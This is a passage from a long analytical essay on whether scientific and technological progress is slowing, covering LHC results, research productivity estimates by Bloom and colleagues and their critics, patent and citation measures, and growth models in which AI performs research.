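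Supersymmetry would explain the cancellation. In this theory, every known particle has a heavier partner whose correction has the opposite sign. The two corrections nearly cancel as long as the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs boson. The lightest partner might also be stable and make up dark matter.

The LHC has found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. In the simplest versions of the theory, its experiments have ruled out partners of the gluon up to masses of about 2 TeV. Supersymmetry could still be true if the partners are heavier or decay in ways that are hard to detect. But heavier partners would cancel the corrections to the Higgs mass less completely, which weakens the original reason for believing in them.

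Physicists have also looked for dark matter directly, using tanks of liquid xenon deep underground, where a passing particle might strike a nucleus and produce a flash of light. The LZ experiment in South Dakota is more than 10,000 times as sensitive as the best xenon detector of 2007, but it has not detected dark matter either. These searches have ruled out a large range of candidates, but dark matter may consist of something the tanks could never detect, such as much lighter particles called axions.

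### How the recent anomalies ended

Experiments sometimes disagree with the Standard Model. Physicists express the size of a disagreement in standard deviations, or "sigma". They claim a discovery at five sigma, because chance alone would produce an excess that large only about once in 3.5 million tries. Chance produces a three-sigma excess about once in 740 tries, so 2,000 independent measurements should yield two or three such excesses even if the theory is correct.

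In December 2015 the LHC's two largest experiments saw more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote some 500 papers to explain the excess, which disappeared when more data arrived the next summer. In 2021 LHCb reported, at 3.1 sigma, that certain decays produced muons less often than electrons. The effect vanished in 2022, after the researchers found that they had mistaken other particles for electrons.

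The muon's magnetism was a more serious anomaly. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and its strength depends slightly on every particle that exists, including undiscovered ones. By 2023 the measured value differed from the standard prediction of 2020 by about five sigma. Fermilab's final result, published in 2025, confirmed the measurement with a precision of 127 parts per billion. By then, theorists had recalculated the effect of the strong force using supercomputers instead of data from electron–positron collisions, and the new prediction agreed with experiment to within 0.6 sigma. The anomaly is gone for now, but nobody has fully explained why the two methods give different results.

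The mass of the W boson is less settled. In 2022 CDF, one of the old Tevatron experiments, published a value of 80,433 MeV (a thousand MeV make one GeV), with an uncertainty of 9 MeV. The Standard Model predicts about 80,357 MeV, a difference of seven sigma. In 2024 the LHC's CMS experiment obtained 80,360 MeV with nearly the same precision, which closely matches the prediction. Most physicists suspect an error in the CDF analysis, though no one has identified it.

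Some smaller discrepancies remain, mostly in rare decays of particles that contain a bottom quark, where the strong force makes predictions uncertain. The failures of the last decade are a reason to expect little from these discrepancies, but they don't prove that none are real. The shortage of solar neutrinos also looked like a mistake, and physicists took more than thirty years to confirm that it was real.

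### Bad methods or nothing to find

In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the theorist Lee Smolin argued that physicists knew little more for certain about the basic laws than they had in the 1970s. He blamed the dominance of string theory, in which elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. He thought universities gave jobs to people who extended this programme and had little room for anyone who questioned its foundations. In *Not Even Wrong*, published the same year, Peter Woit argued that string theory allows so many possible universes that it makes no definite prediction, so no experiment can refute it.

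Sabine Hossenfelder's *Lost in Math* (2018) criticizes the reasoning that led physicists to expect supersymmetry. Theorists disliked the delicate cancellation in the Higgs mass because it looked improbable. Hossenfelder argues that calling it improbable is meaningless, because physicists have observed only one universe and don't know how often its constants take other values. On her account, theorists presented a preference for beautiful theories as a calculation. Defenders of the reasoning can point to 1974, when Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the charm quark's mass from the size of a quantum correction, shortly before experimenters found the quark at about that mass. But Gaillard and Lee had a measured quantity to fit, which the argument for supersymmetry lacks.

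There may be no new particles at energies that anyone can reach. The Standard Model, with neutrino masses added, remains consistent at energies far above the LHC's range, and the heavy neutrino partners in the earlier calculation could be billions of times too heavy for the LHC to produce. If so, physicists in a better-organised profession would have been less surprised by the LHC's results but would have found no more particles there.

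The critics explain persuasively why so many theorists expected the wrong thing, but they explain the absence of discoveries less well, because a new particle could appear in the detectors whatever theorists believed. Expectations do somewhat affect what experiments find. Physicists choose which machines to build, and because the LHC's detectors discard almost all collisions within moments, they also choose which collisions to keep, partly by what they expect to see. Even so, after fifteen years of searches for many kinds of particle, it seems more likely that there is little new to find at the LHC's energies than that hundreds of analyses looked in the wrong places.

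Smolin's explanation is harder to dismiss for quantum gravity, where there are almost no data. Theorists there can rely only on each other's judgement to decide which ideas deserve work, so hiring and fashion can influence what the field studies for decades. But the lack of data would slow any community, however well it chose its members.

Another explanation, which applies to science in general, is that early researchers take the best discoveries. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) suggests that physics advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, despite a huge increase in resources. To illustrate why, he simulates 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty, and researchers take turns choosing the best set they can manage. The first researcher collects 801 points of importance on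 average, the second 310 and the third 246. The
 scores fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent, which is not the exponential decline Chollet describes. The simulation shows only that people who choose first get the best discoveries from a fixed supply, and the two sides dispute whether the supply in physics is fixed. Chollet's comparison of the two half-centuries is an impression, though surveys that ask scientists to rank discoveries give it somewhat firmer support.

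Defenders of the field add that particle physics is only part of fundamental physics. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which hardly anyone had expected. In 2015 the LIGO detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding black holes by measuring changes in length far smaller than a proton. Satellites have mapped the afterglow of the Big Bang well enough to show that the Big Bang happened 13.8 billion years ago. In 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies reported signs that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, may be weakening, though not yet at five sigma.

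These are major advances in knowledge of the universe, and they are strong evidence against any claim that physics as a whole has stood still. They are weaker evidence that physicists have found new laws. The detection of gravitational waves confirmed a prediction that Einstein made in 1916. The accelerating expansion of the universe was a surprise that bears on basic laws, but physicists have named its cause without explaining it.

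### Whether technology needs new laws

Technology has depended on fundamental physics before, usually after a delay of decades.

| Discovery | Later technology | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic induction, 1831 | Public power stations, 1882 | 51 years |
| Theory of electromagnetic waves, 1865 | Transatlantic radio, 1901 | 36 years |
| Stimulated emission of light, 1917 | Laser, 1960 | 43 years |
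| Quantum mechanics, 1926 | Transistor, 1947 | 21 years |
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | Nuclear electricity for a public grid, 1954 | 16 years |

Computer chips illustrate the steps between a physical theory and its practical use. In 1931 Alan Wilson used the quantum theory of electrons in crystals to explain why some materials conduct electricity, others don't, and semiconductors fall in between. Engineers at Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, and Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, 45 years after Erwin Schrödinger published his equation.

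The table includes only discoveries that turned out to be useful, so it cannot show how often that happens. If physics stopped producing new laws in the mid-1970s, and technology follows discoveries by 16 to 51 years, as in the table, the effect on technology should have begun between about 1990 and the 2020s. That is too late to explain why productivity growth fell in 1973.

The timing of the slowdown after 2004 is more consistent with its having been caused by the pause in physics. But the pause could have caused it only if engineers could have used the missing discoveries, and the discoveries physicists did make suggest otherwise. A top quark exists for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second, and no product depends on the W, Z or Higgs boson, decades after theorists described them. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that any unknown particle that interacted strongly enough with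 ordinary matter to be useful, and was light enough to make easily, would already have turned up in experiments. On this argument, any remaining particles must be very heavy, very short-lived or interact very weakly with atoms, which makes them unpromising for engineering.

The argument fits 1973 better if the supply of useful new laws ran out in the 1930s, when physicists discovered the last particles with large practical uses, such as the neutron and the positron. Technologies based on those laws would then have arrived mostly between the late 1940s and the 1980s, which would roughly fit a slowdown in the 1970s. This is speculative, because a handful of cases gives only a vague idea of the usual delay between discovery and use. It also makes the Standard Model irrelevant to the slowdown, since the supply would have run out forty years before the theory was complete.

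Engineers are still finding new uses for the known laws of physics. In 1988 physicists discovered that the electrical resistance of certain thin layers of metal changes sharply in a magnetic field, and by 1997 manufacturers were using the effect to read hard disks. This required no new particle or force. Blue LEDs and lithium batteries also came from learning how known atoms behave in new combinations. The obstacles to better chips described earlier, such as leaking current and the cost of factories, arise from known laws, and a theory of quantum gravity would not remove them.

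Particle physics has also helped technology through its equipment. According to Symmetry, more than 17,000 accelerators are in operation, and thousands of hospitals use them to treat cancer. Shiltsev and Zimmermann report that accelerators have contributed to a Nobel Prize in physics about once every three years. The intense X-rays accelerators produce have also led to prizes in chemistry. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989. None of these benefits required the discovery of a new particle, so engineers would lose more if physicists stopped building difficult machines than if the machines kept confirming the Standard Model.

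## Research effort and what it yields

Chip manufacturers and particle physicists both spend far more on each advance than they did fifty years ago. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether the same is true of research in general. The four economists (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb) started from an identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

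This holds by definition, because research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers. It becomes testable when combined with the assumption, made in many economic models, that research productivity never changes. If the assumption is right, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

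### How Bloom and colleagues measure effort

The measure of growth depends on the field and may be the number of transistors on a chip, the yield of an acre of corn or, for the whole economy, total factor productivity (TFP). Effort is harder to measure, because laboratories report their spending but not how many good researchers they have. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimate effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

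Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million in a year when such a man earns $50,000, and $40 million in a later year when he earns $100,000. Its spending has quadrupled, but the number of researchers it could hire has only doubled, from 200 to 400. The method also converts equipment spending into the number of people it could have paid for. It roughly adjusts for talent too, since less able people hired at lower pay as a field grows add less to the total.

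### The chip calculation

For chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 companies that make equipment for them. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. (This is the continuously compounded equivalent of the 41 percent given earlier, and both mean a doubling every two years.) Over those 43 years, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year, which halves it every ten years.

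If research effort in 1971 is set at 1, each unit of effort produced 35 percentage points of growth in 1971 and 35/18, or about 1.9, in 2014. An industry with as many researchers as in 1971 but the research productivity of 2014 would have needed 36 years, instead of two, to double the number of transistors on a chip. That figure is probably a little too high, because a smaller industry would have had more of the easy improvements left to find in 2014.

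The factor of 18 depends on which firms are included and how much of their research is counted. In 1970, 75 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were. When Bloom and colleagues count each firm's research in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, research effort rises 8-fold. For Intel alone it rises 347-fold, but that mostly reflects Intel's growth from a company with only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

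On Nintil, Ricón repeated the calculation with only TSMC, which manufactures chips but does not design them, and the companies that supply manufacturing equipment. Effort still rose about 8-fold in only twenty years, from 1995 to 2015. He also noticed that Intel's research spending grew much faster than that of its rival AMD, whose processors later improved more. Some of the decline in research productivity may therefore come from particular companies getting worse at research. But he found no plausible choice of firms that would make productivity constant.

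### Crops, medicine and firms

The table gives the results for other fields. Where there are two figures, the first comes from a broad measure of research and the second from a narrow one.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5- or 23-fold | 12- or 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7- or 23-fold | 6- or 19-fold |
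| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2- or 6-fold | 4- or 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7- or 11-fold | rose 1.7-fold, or fell 4-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer deaths | 1975–2006 | 3.5- or 14-fold | 1.2- or 5-fold |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | 5- or 24-fold | 5- or 25-fold |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades from 1980 | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| Whole economy | from the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

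Crop yields grew by about 1.5 percent a year. The narrow measure of research counts only work on breeding and genetically modifying seeds, while the broad one adds work on pesticides and weedkillers. The only case in the table where research became more productive is cotton on the broad measure.

The medical results are less reliable. For new drugs, Bloom and colleagues count approvals by the US regulator, so a cure counts the same as a slight improvement on an old treatment. For cancer and heart disease, they estimate the years of life saved by falling death rates and compare them with the number of publications or clinical trials on each disease. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. However, scientists may publish more papers from the same amount of work, and a treatment may save lives decades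 after the research behind it. Cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

For firms, the measure of ideas is sales growth, and research productivity fell in 78 to 88 percent of them, depending on how many decades of data they had. This is probably the weakest evidence, because a company's sales growth usually slows as it gets larger, even if its researchers are as inventive as ever. But Nintil mentions a later study that used the same method and also found a decline among firms in Germany and China.

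### The whole economy

Each technology might well become harder to improve as it ages. If new technologies make up for this, as transistors did for vacuum tubes, research productivity could fall in each field without falling overall. Bloom and colleagues therefore applied the identity to the whole American economy, where any benefit from opening new fields should appear in TFP. They measured effort by spending on what the national accounts call intellectual property, which is mainly R&D but also includes software, books and films.

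Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold, while research productivity, meaning growth in total factor productivity (TFP) per unit of research effort, has fallen 41-fold. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the rise in effort accounts for the rest. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant.

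The decline in research productivity does not explain the slowdown of 1973, because it was just as rapid during the post-war boom, when the economy grew fast. By the same estimates, research productivity fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s and eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, which is a little over 5 percent a year in both periods. The decline shows that steady growth has needed ever more research, but something else must have changed around 1973.

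The reason each researcher achieves less is also uncertain. Benjamin Jones, another economist, found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams, which suggests that people must learn more before they can add anything new. Bloom and colleagues also consider whether large firms are doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. If so, good ideas may be as easy to find as before, but fewer researchers are looking for them.

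### Whether percentages are the right yardstick

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They say "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a percentage should be the benchmark. If each idea instead adds a fixed amount to productivity, as in Philippon's linear model of TFP, research productivity looks very different.

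In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show how much estimates of research productivity in chips depend on how progress is measured. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971, while the number of researchers was 18 times as large. Productivity per researcher therefore rose about 64,000-fold if progress is measured in transistors added, but fell 18-fold if it is measured in percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues add that Bloom et al. are inconsistent in measuring medical progress in years of life and crop yields in percentages, though both have grown roughly linearly.

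It is possible to work out how much the choice of yardstick can change in each case. If $A$ is the level of a technology, $\Delta A$ is its gain in a year and $S$ is research effort, then

$$\frac{\Delta A}{S} = A \times \frac{\Delta A / A}{S}.$$

The left side is research productivity in fixed amounts, and the last fraction is research productivity in percentages. Switching from percentages to amounts therefore divides any fall in research productivity by the factor by which the technology has grown. Transistor counts have grown more than a million-fold, which turns the fall into a rise. Crop yields have only about doubled, so for corn the fall shrinks from 12- or 52-fold to about 6- or 26-fold. American TFP is about 2.8 times its 1947 level. Even if it has quadrupled since the 1930s, research productivity in the whole economy has fallen about tenfold when measured in amounts.

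For chips, percentages are the more sensible measure. The first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, and adding another 2,300 to the 336 billion in Nvidia's Rubin would make no noticeable difference. The objection is correct in principle, but it shows research productivity holding up only for chips, where it is least convincing. Bloom and colleagues made a related point in their 2021 reply to the critique, arguing that if even linear growth requires exponentially increasing research effort, exponential growth must be harder still.

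Guzey and colleagues make a better objection, that total factor productivity (TFP) should not be used at all because it reflects much besides technology. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, and Italy's was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although neither country lost technological knowledge. A fall in TFP growth per researcher may therefore have little to do with research.

Guzey and colleagues also question whether pay reliably reflects talent. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about a fifth more than the average male graduate. If many of the best engineers later left semiconductors for software, the industry may have replaced them with people who were paid nearly as much but invented far less. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the 8-fold rise in research effort disappears if half the research went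 into other products, such as solar cells, and the typical researcher became a quarter as productive. They find this conclusion implausible themselves, and it requires a very large loss of talent.

### Counting patents instead of growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that the original study measures research and growth but not ideas, and attributes any shortfall in growth to research. They use patents as the measure of ideas and test separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still produce growth. They link Census records from 1977 to 2021, covering all American private nonfarm firms with employees, to the patents those firms obtained.

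Fort and colleagues find no general decline in the first step. Adjusted for inflation, research spending roughly tripled, but patents per dollar still rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly traded companies, patents per dollar fell, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. Manufacturing firms held most patents in the 1970s but only 30 percent by the 2010s, so studies of large manufacturers miss much recent invention. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' pay. This makes their result more cautious, because pay usually rises faster than prices, so adjusting for pay would have shown a smaller increase in effort and a larger rise in patents per dollar.

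In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase was associated with nearly 5 percent more. A firm that doubles its research budget still gets only about 40 percent more patents, so returns diminish within each firm, but less than they used to.

The second step also seems not to have weakened. Between 1977 and 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had 1.2 points faster growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The part of sales growth that firms' own patents and hiring do not account for did decline. Among patenting firms, it added 8 points to total sales growth between 2002 and 2007, then subtracted 3 points between 2007 and 2012 and 1 point between 2012 and 2017. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms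 may be learning less from each other's ideas.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they define an idea differently. Suppose one firm has 100 patents and gains 10, while another has 1,000 and gains 100. Both stocks have grown by 10 percent. If sales per worker rise equally at both firms, each new patent at the larger firm has contributed a tenth as much to the increase. The link Fort and colleagues find is with percentage growth in patents, so it could stay steady for decades while firms needed more and more patents for the same result. They acknowledge that a rising number of patents does not guarantee faster growth in the stock. They add that the country's total stock has grown at an increasing rate, which would be strong evidence against Bloom and colleagues if a patent meant the same thing in every period.

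Patent counts are probably not a reliable measure of invention. Firms keep many inventions secret, patent others mainly to block competitors, and respond to changes in the law, such as the American court rulings that made software much easier to patent in the 1990s. Fort and colleagues try to account for quality by counting citations from other firms and by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell sharply, but ended higher than they started. Even this measure may favour industries where new vocabulary spreads quickly. It is good evidence that American firms have not stopped inventing, but a poor guide to how much a typical invention is worth.

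### Why good ideas might not spread

If firms invent as much as ever, some other part of the economy must be holding back growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that the problem lies in markets. In its hypothetical example, agricultural research keeps producing better seeds, but farmers never hear of them or find it too risky to switch. Yields would stagnate, and anyone who measured ideas by yields would wrongly conclude that the research had failed.

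More generally, an economy's productivity depends on how much of the market its most productive firms win. Suppose two firms share a market equally, and one produces 100 units per worker and the other 200, so the average is 150. If both improve by 10 percent, the average rises to 165. But if the better firm's share also falls to 40 percent, the average rises only to 154. Asterisk cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that American firms kept improving at the old rate while less productive ones gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute most of the decline in competition to firms no longer catching up with their industry's leaders.

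According to the essay, nobody knows why this happened. Large firms may use their power to keep rivals out, regulation may favour established companies, or investors may have become worse at finding good new companies. Weaker competition is a plausible explanation for the years since about 2000, when most of the evidence for it begins, but that is too late to explain the slowdown of 1973. It also can't explain the chip results, because transistor counts measure the technology directly and manufacturers have not been slow to adopt denser chips.

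### How scientists rank discoveries

Basic science has no yield or sales figures, so researchers have asked scientists to judge the importance of discoveries. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen published a survey of this kind in *The Atlantic* in 2018. They showed 93 physicists from leading departments pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which was more important. From 1,370 comparisons, they calculated how often the physicists chose a discovery from one decade over one from another.

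In physics, scientists ranked discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest, a period that included general relativity and quantum mechanics. Later decades ranked lower, though the 1960s partly recovered because of early work on the Standard Model and the discovery of the Big Bang's afterglow. In chemistry and medicine, scientists ranked discoveries made after the Second World War slightly higher than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that major discoveries had come at a nearly constant rate while the number of scientists and the money they spent grew enormously.

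The survey has several weaknesses. Older discoveries are more familiar, since every physics student learns quantum mechanics, and their importance has had longer to become clear. The survey stopped at 1990 because the Nobel committee had honoured few discoveries made after that. And since the committee gives one prize a year in each field, however much scientists discover, the survey compares only the best work of each period. This last limitation partly supports the conclusion, because the best discovery of the year should be better if many more people are searching, just as the fastest runner in a large city is usually faster than the fastest in a village. In physics, the best discoveries seem to have become less impressive.

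*Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?*, a 2019 review by Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood, covers a wider range of evidence and concludes that progress is slowing. It cites productivity, patents, crop yields, life expectancy, Moore's law and the output of individual researchers. The agreement among these measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because several overlap with the data that Bloom and colleagues use and most measure technology or the economy. Science could do well while companies failed to use its results. The review provides better evidence of a fall in output per researcher than of a slowdown in science as a whole.

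### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Another approach is to examine how scientists cite each other's work. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it and ignore what came before. If it only extends earlier work, they should cite both. The "CD index" turns this into a score:

$$CD = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 10, 4 and 6, the score is (10 − 4)/(10 + 4 + 6), or 0.3. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

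Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. But the number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed. They became a smaller share of a much larger total, the same pattern that Collison and Nielsen found with Nobel Prizes.

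Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faulty data cause much of the decline. If the database lists no references for a paper, $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero, and a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. Many such papers do have references that are missing from the database, and these gaps are more common for older papers. Holst and colleagues also found that the plotting software had left these perfect scores off a chart in the original study.

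A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose papers with recorded references always average 0.02, and references are missing for 30 percent of old papers but only 5 percent of new ones. The average score then falls by almost 80 percent, from 0.31 to 0.07, even though science has not changed.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remains when they leave out papers without references, and that their critics' own statistical model shows it too. They added that the critics' database had nearly three times as many papers without references. If they are right, the decline is real, but the original figure of over 90 percent is not necessarily reliable. Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes it more likely that a later paper will happen to cite one of the same sources and lower the earlier paper's score. So far, the index somewhat supports the view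 that science has become less disruptive, but it does not reliably measure by how much.

### Chips and physics compared

Particle physics has no growth rate to divide by the number of researchers, but like chip making, it has used far more resources without progressing faster. Chip makers used 18 times the research effort to maintain a steady rate of improvement. Colliders cost about 20 times as much in real terms as those of forty years earlier, yet collision energy has grown more slowly and physicists have made fewer surprising discoveries.

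One likely reason for the difference is how the research is funded. Better chips brought in revenue that paid for more research, so effort could rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. This rapid growth in effort may be why research productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors, even though Bloom and colleagues find that diminishing returns are weaker there than in the economy as a whole. Collider discoveries bring in no revenue, so collider budgets depend on governments.

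Nintil points out that it isn't obvious why problems should get harder faster than tools get better. CERN is far more complicated than Marie Curie's laboratory, but its physicists have computers and materials that she lacked. Even so, problems have got harder faster than tools have improved in both fields. Engineers now design chips on computers vastly more powerful than those of 1971, yet doubling the number of transistors in two years takes many times as many people as it did then.

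## The conditions for self-accelerating growth

For most of history, tools seem to have improved faster than problems got harder, unlike in chips and particle physics since 1970. Until about the middle of the twentieth century, world population and output grew faster as they got larger, roughly following the hyperbolic curve defined earlier. Whether technology could speed up its own progress again depends on what drove that growth and what ended it.

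### How hyperbolic growth ended

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* that fitted estimates of world population over almost two thousand years. With $t$ as the calendar year, it was

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and they calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November. The table compares the formula's results with later United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

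| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years after publication the formula was slightly too cautious. Over the next thirty it went badly wrong.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the earlier pattern. He assumed that each person has about the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed that population grew until food ran short, so better technology soon led to more people rather than higher incomes. Under these assumptions, a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05 percent a year, a population of a billion grows by 0.5 percent.

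Kremer found some support for his theory in regions that lost contact with each other when the ice sheets melted and the sea rose. By 1500 the largest of them, the Old World, had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, people had died out. The theory predicts this order, but five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size, such as in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

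The loop broke because people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated, so better technology no longer led to more inventors. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. World population growth peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent.

In a 2019 post, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander argues that the world economy stopped accelerating because people had smaller families. He considers the singularity a reasonable extrapolation of the data up to about 1960.

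The date when the acceleration ended is debatable. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite an analysis by Tom Davidson that puts it at about 1900. Alexander's explanation addresses why growth stopped speeding up, but it doesn't account for the later slowdown in productivity growth in 1973, because research effort kept rising quickly after 1960 as universities expanded and firms spent more on laboratories.

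David Roodman fitted a similar curve to world output in 2020, using figures from 10,000 BC onwards and allowing for random shocks. His median date for infinite output was 2047, although he did not expect output to become infinite. The early data are a serious weakness because nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC. Researchers estimate it by multiplying a rough population figure by an assumed income per person. Ben Garfinkel argues that researchers cannot use such data to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate phases, such as slow growth under farming and faster growth under industry. Philippon's account of rare jumps in productivity is a version of the second view. A smooth hyperbola would suggest a feedback that operated all along, while separate phases may only show that a few inventions were unusually important.

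### The idea production function

Kremer's model assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Economists relax this assumption with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

$$g_A = \delta\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $g_A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is lower. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When technology doubles, the growth rate produced by the same researchers falls by a factor of $2^\beta$.

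Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate $n$. For $g_A$ to stay constant, the rise in $S^\lambda$ has to offset the rise in $A^\beta$ exactly. The first grows at the rate $\lambda n$ and the second at $\beta g_A$, so

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, $\beta$ at 3 and research effort growing 4 percent a year, technology grows 1.3 percent a year. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. Technology can therefore grow exponentially at a steady rate even though ideas get harder to find, but only if the supply of researchers grows steadily.

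The same equation can be used to estimate the exponents. Rearranging it gives $\lambda/\beta = g_A/n$, the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, research effort grew 6.8 percent a year while transistor counts grew 35 percent, so the ratio is about 5. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\beta$ is about 0.2. For total factor productivity (TFP) in the whole American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take a ratio of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, which makes $\beta$ about 3, again with $\lambda$ at 1.

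The second estimate may be too high. If something other than research caused part of the shortfall in growth, as the patent counts of Fort and colleagues suggest, ideas have been getting harder to find more slowly than a $\beta$ of 3 implies. Chips pose a different problem, which becomes clear once technology is used in the research.

### When technology does the research

Suppose now that machines do all the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology. Replacing $S$ with a multiple of $A$ gives

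$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each improvement raises the growth rate, and growth accelerates. If $\lambda$ is smaller, each improvement lowers the growth rate and growth fades. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

The table shows an index that starts at 100 and initially grows at 2 percent a year, with $\lambda$ at 1.

| Years | $\beta$ = 0.2, as for chips | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 3, as for the economy |
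|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 124 | 122 | 118 |
| 25 | 189 | 165 | 141 |
| 50 | 748 | 272 | 173 |
| 60 | 5,590 | 332 | 184 |

With the value for chips, the index becomes infinite after 62.5 years. With the value for the whole economy, the growth rate falls to a quarter of its previous level each time technology doubles, and the first doubling takes 75 years.

Transistor counts have grown at a steady rate even though engineers have long used computers to design chips, probably because computers supplied only part of the research. Suppose that effective effort is the number of human researchers multiplied by $A^m$, where $m$ measures how much better chips help. Then steady growth satisfies $n = (\beta - m)\,g_A$ when $\lambda$ is 1, so the measured 0.2 is $\beta - m$, not $\beta$ itself. The industry had to make up that difference by adding researchers. The acceleration in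 the table assumes that $m$ would rise to 1 if machines took over the research, and that the true $\beta$ is well below 1.

The assumption that effort rises in proportion to $A$ may be too pessimistic for the whole economy. Higher TFP does not increase the number of human researchers, but the supply of AI researchers depends on chips and software, which have improved far faster than TFP. If $\beta$ is 3, research effort would have to rise more than eightfold with each doubling of TFP for growth to accelerate. No society has expanded its human research workforce that quickly relative to its productivity, but the supply of AI researchers might grow that fast for a time.

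Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the equation to AI itself. They define $A$ as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computation. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is the $\lambda/\beta$ above.
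- The percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent.
- The percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

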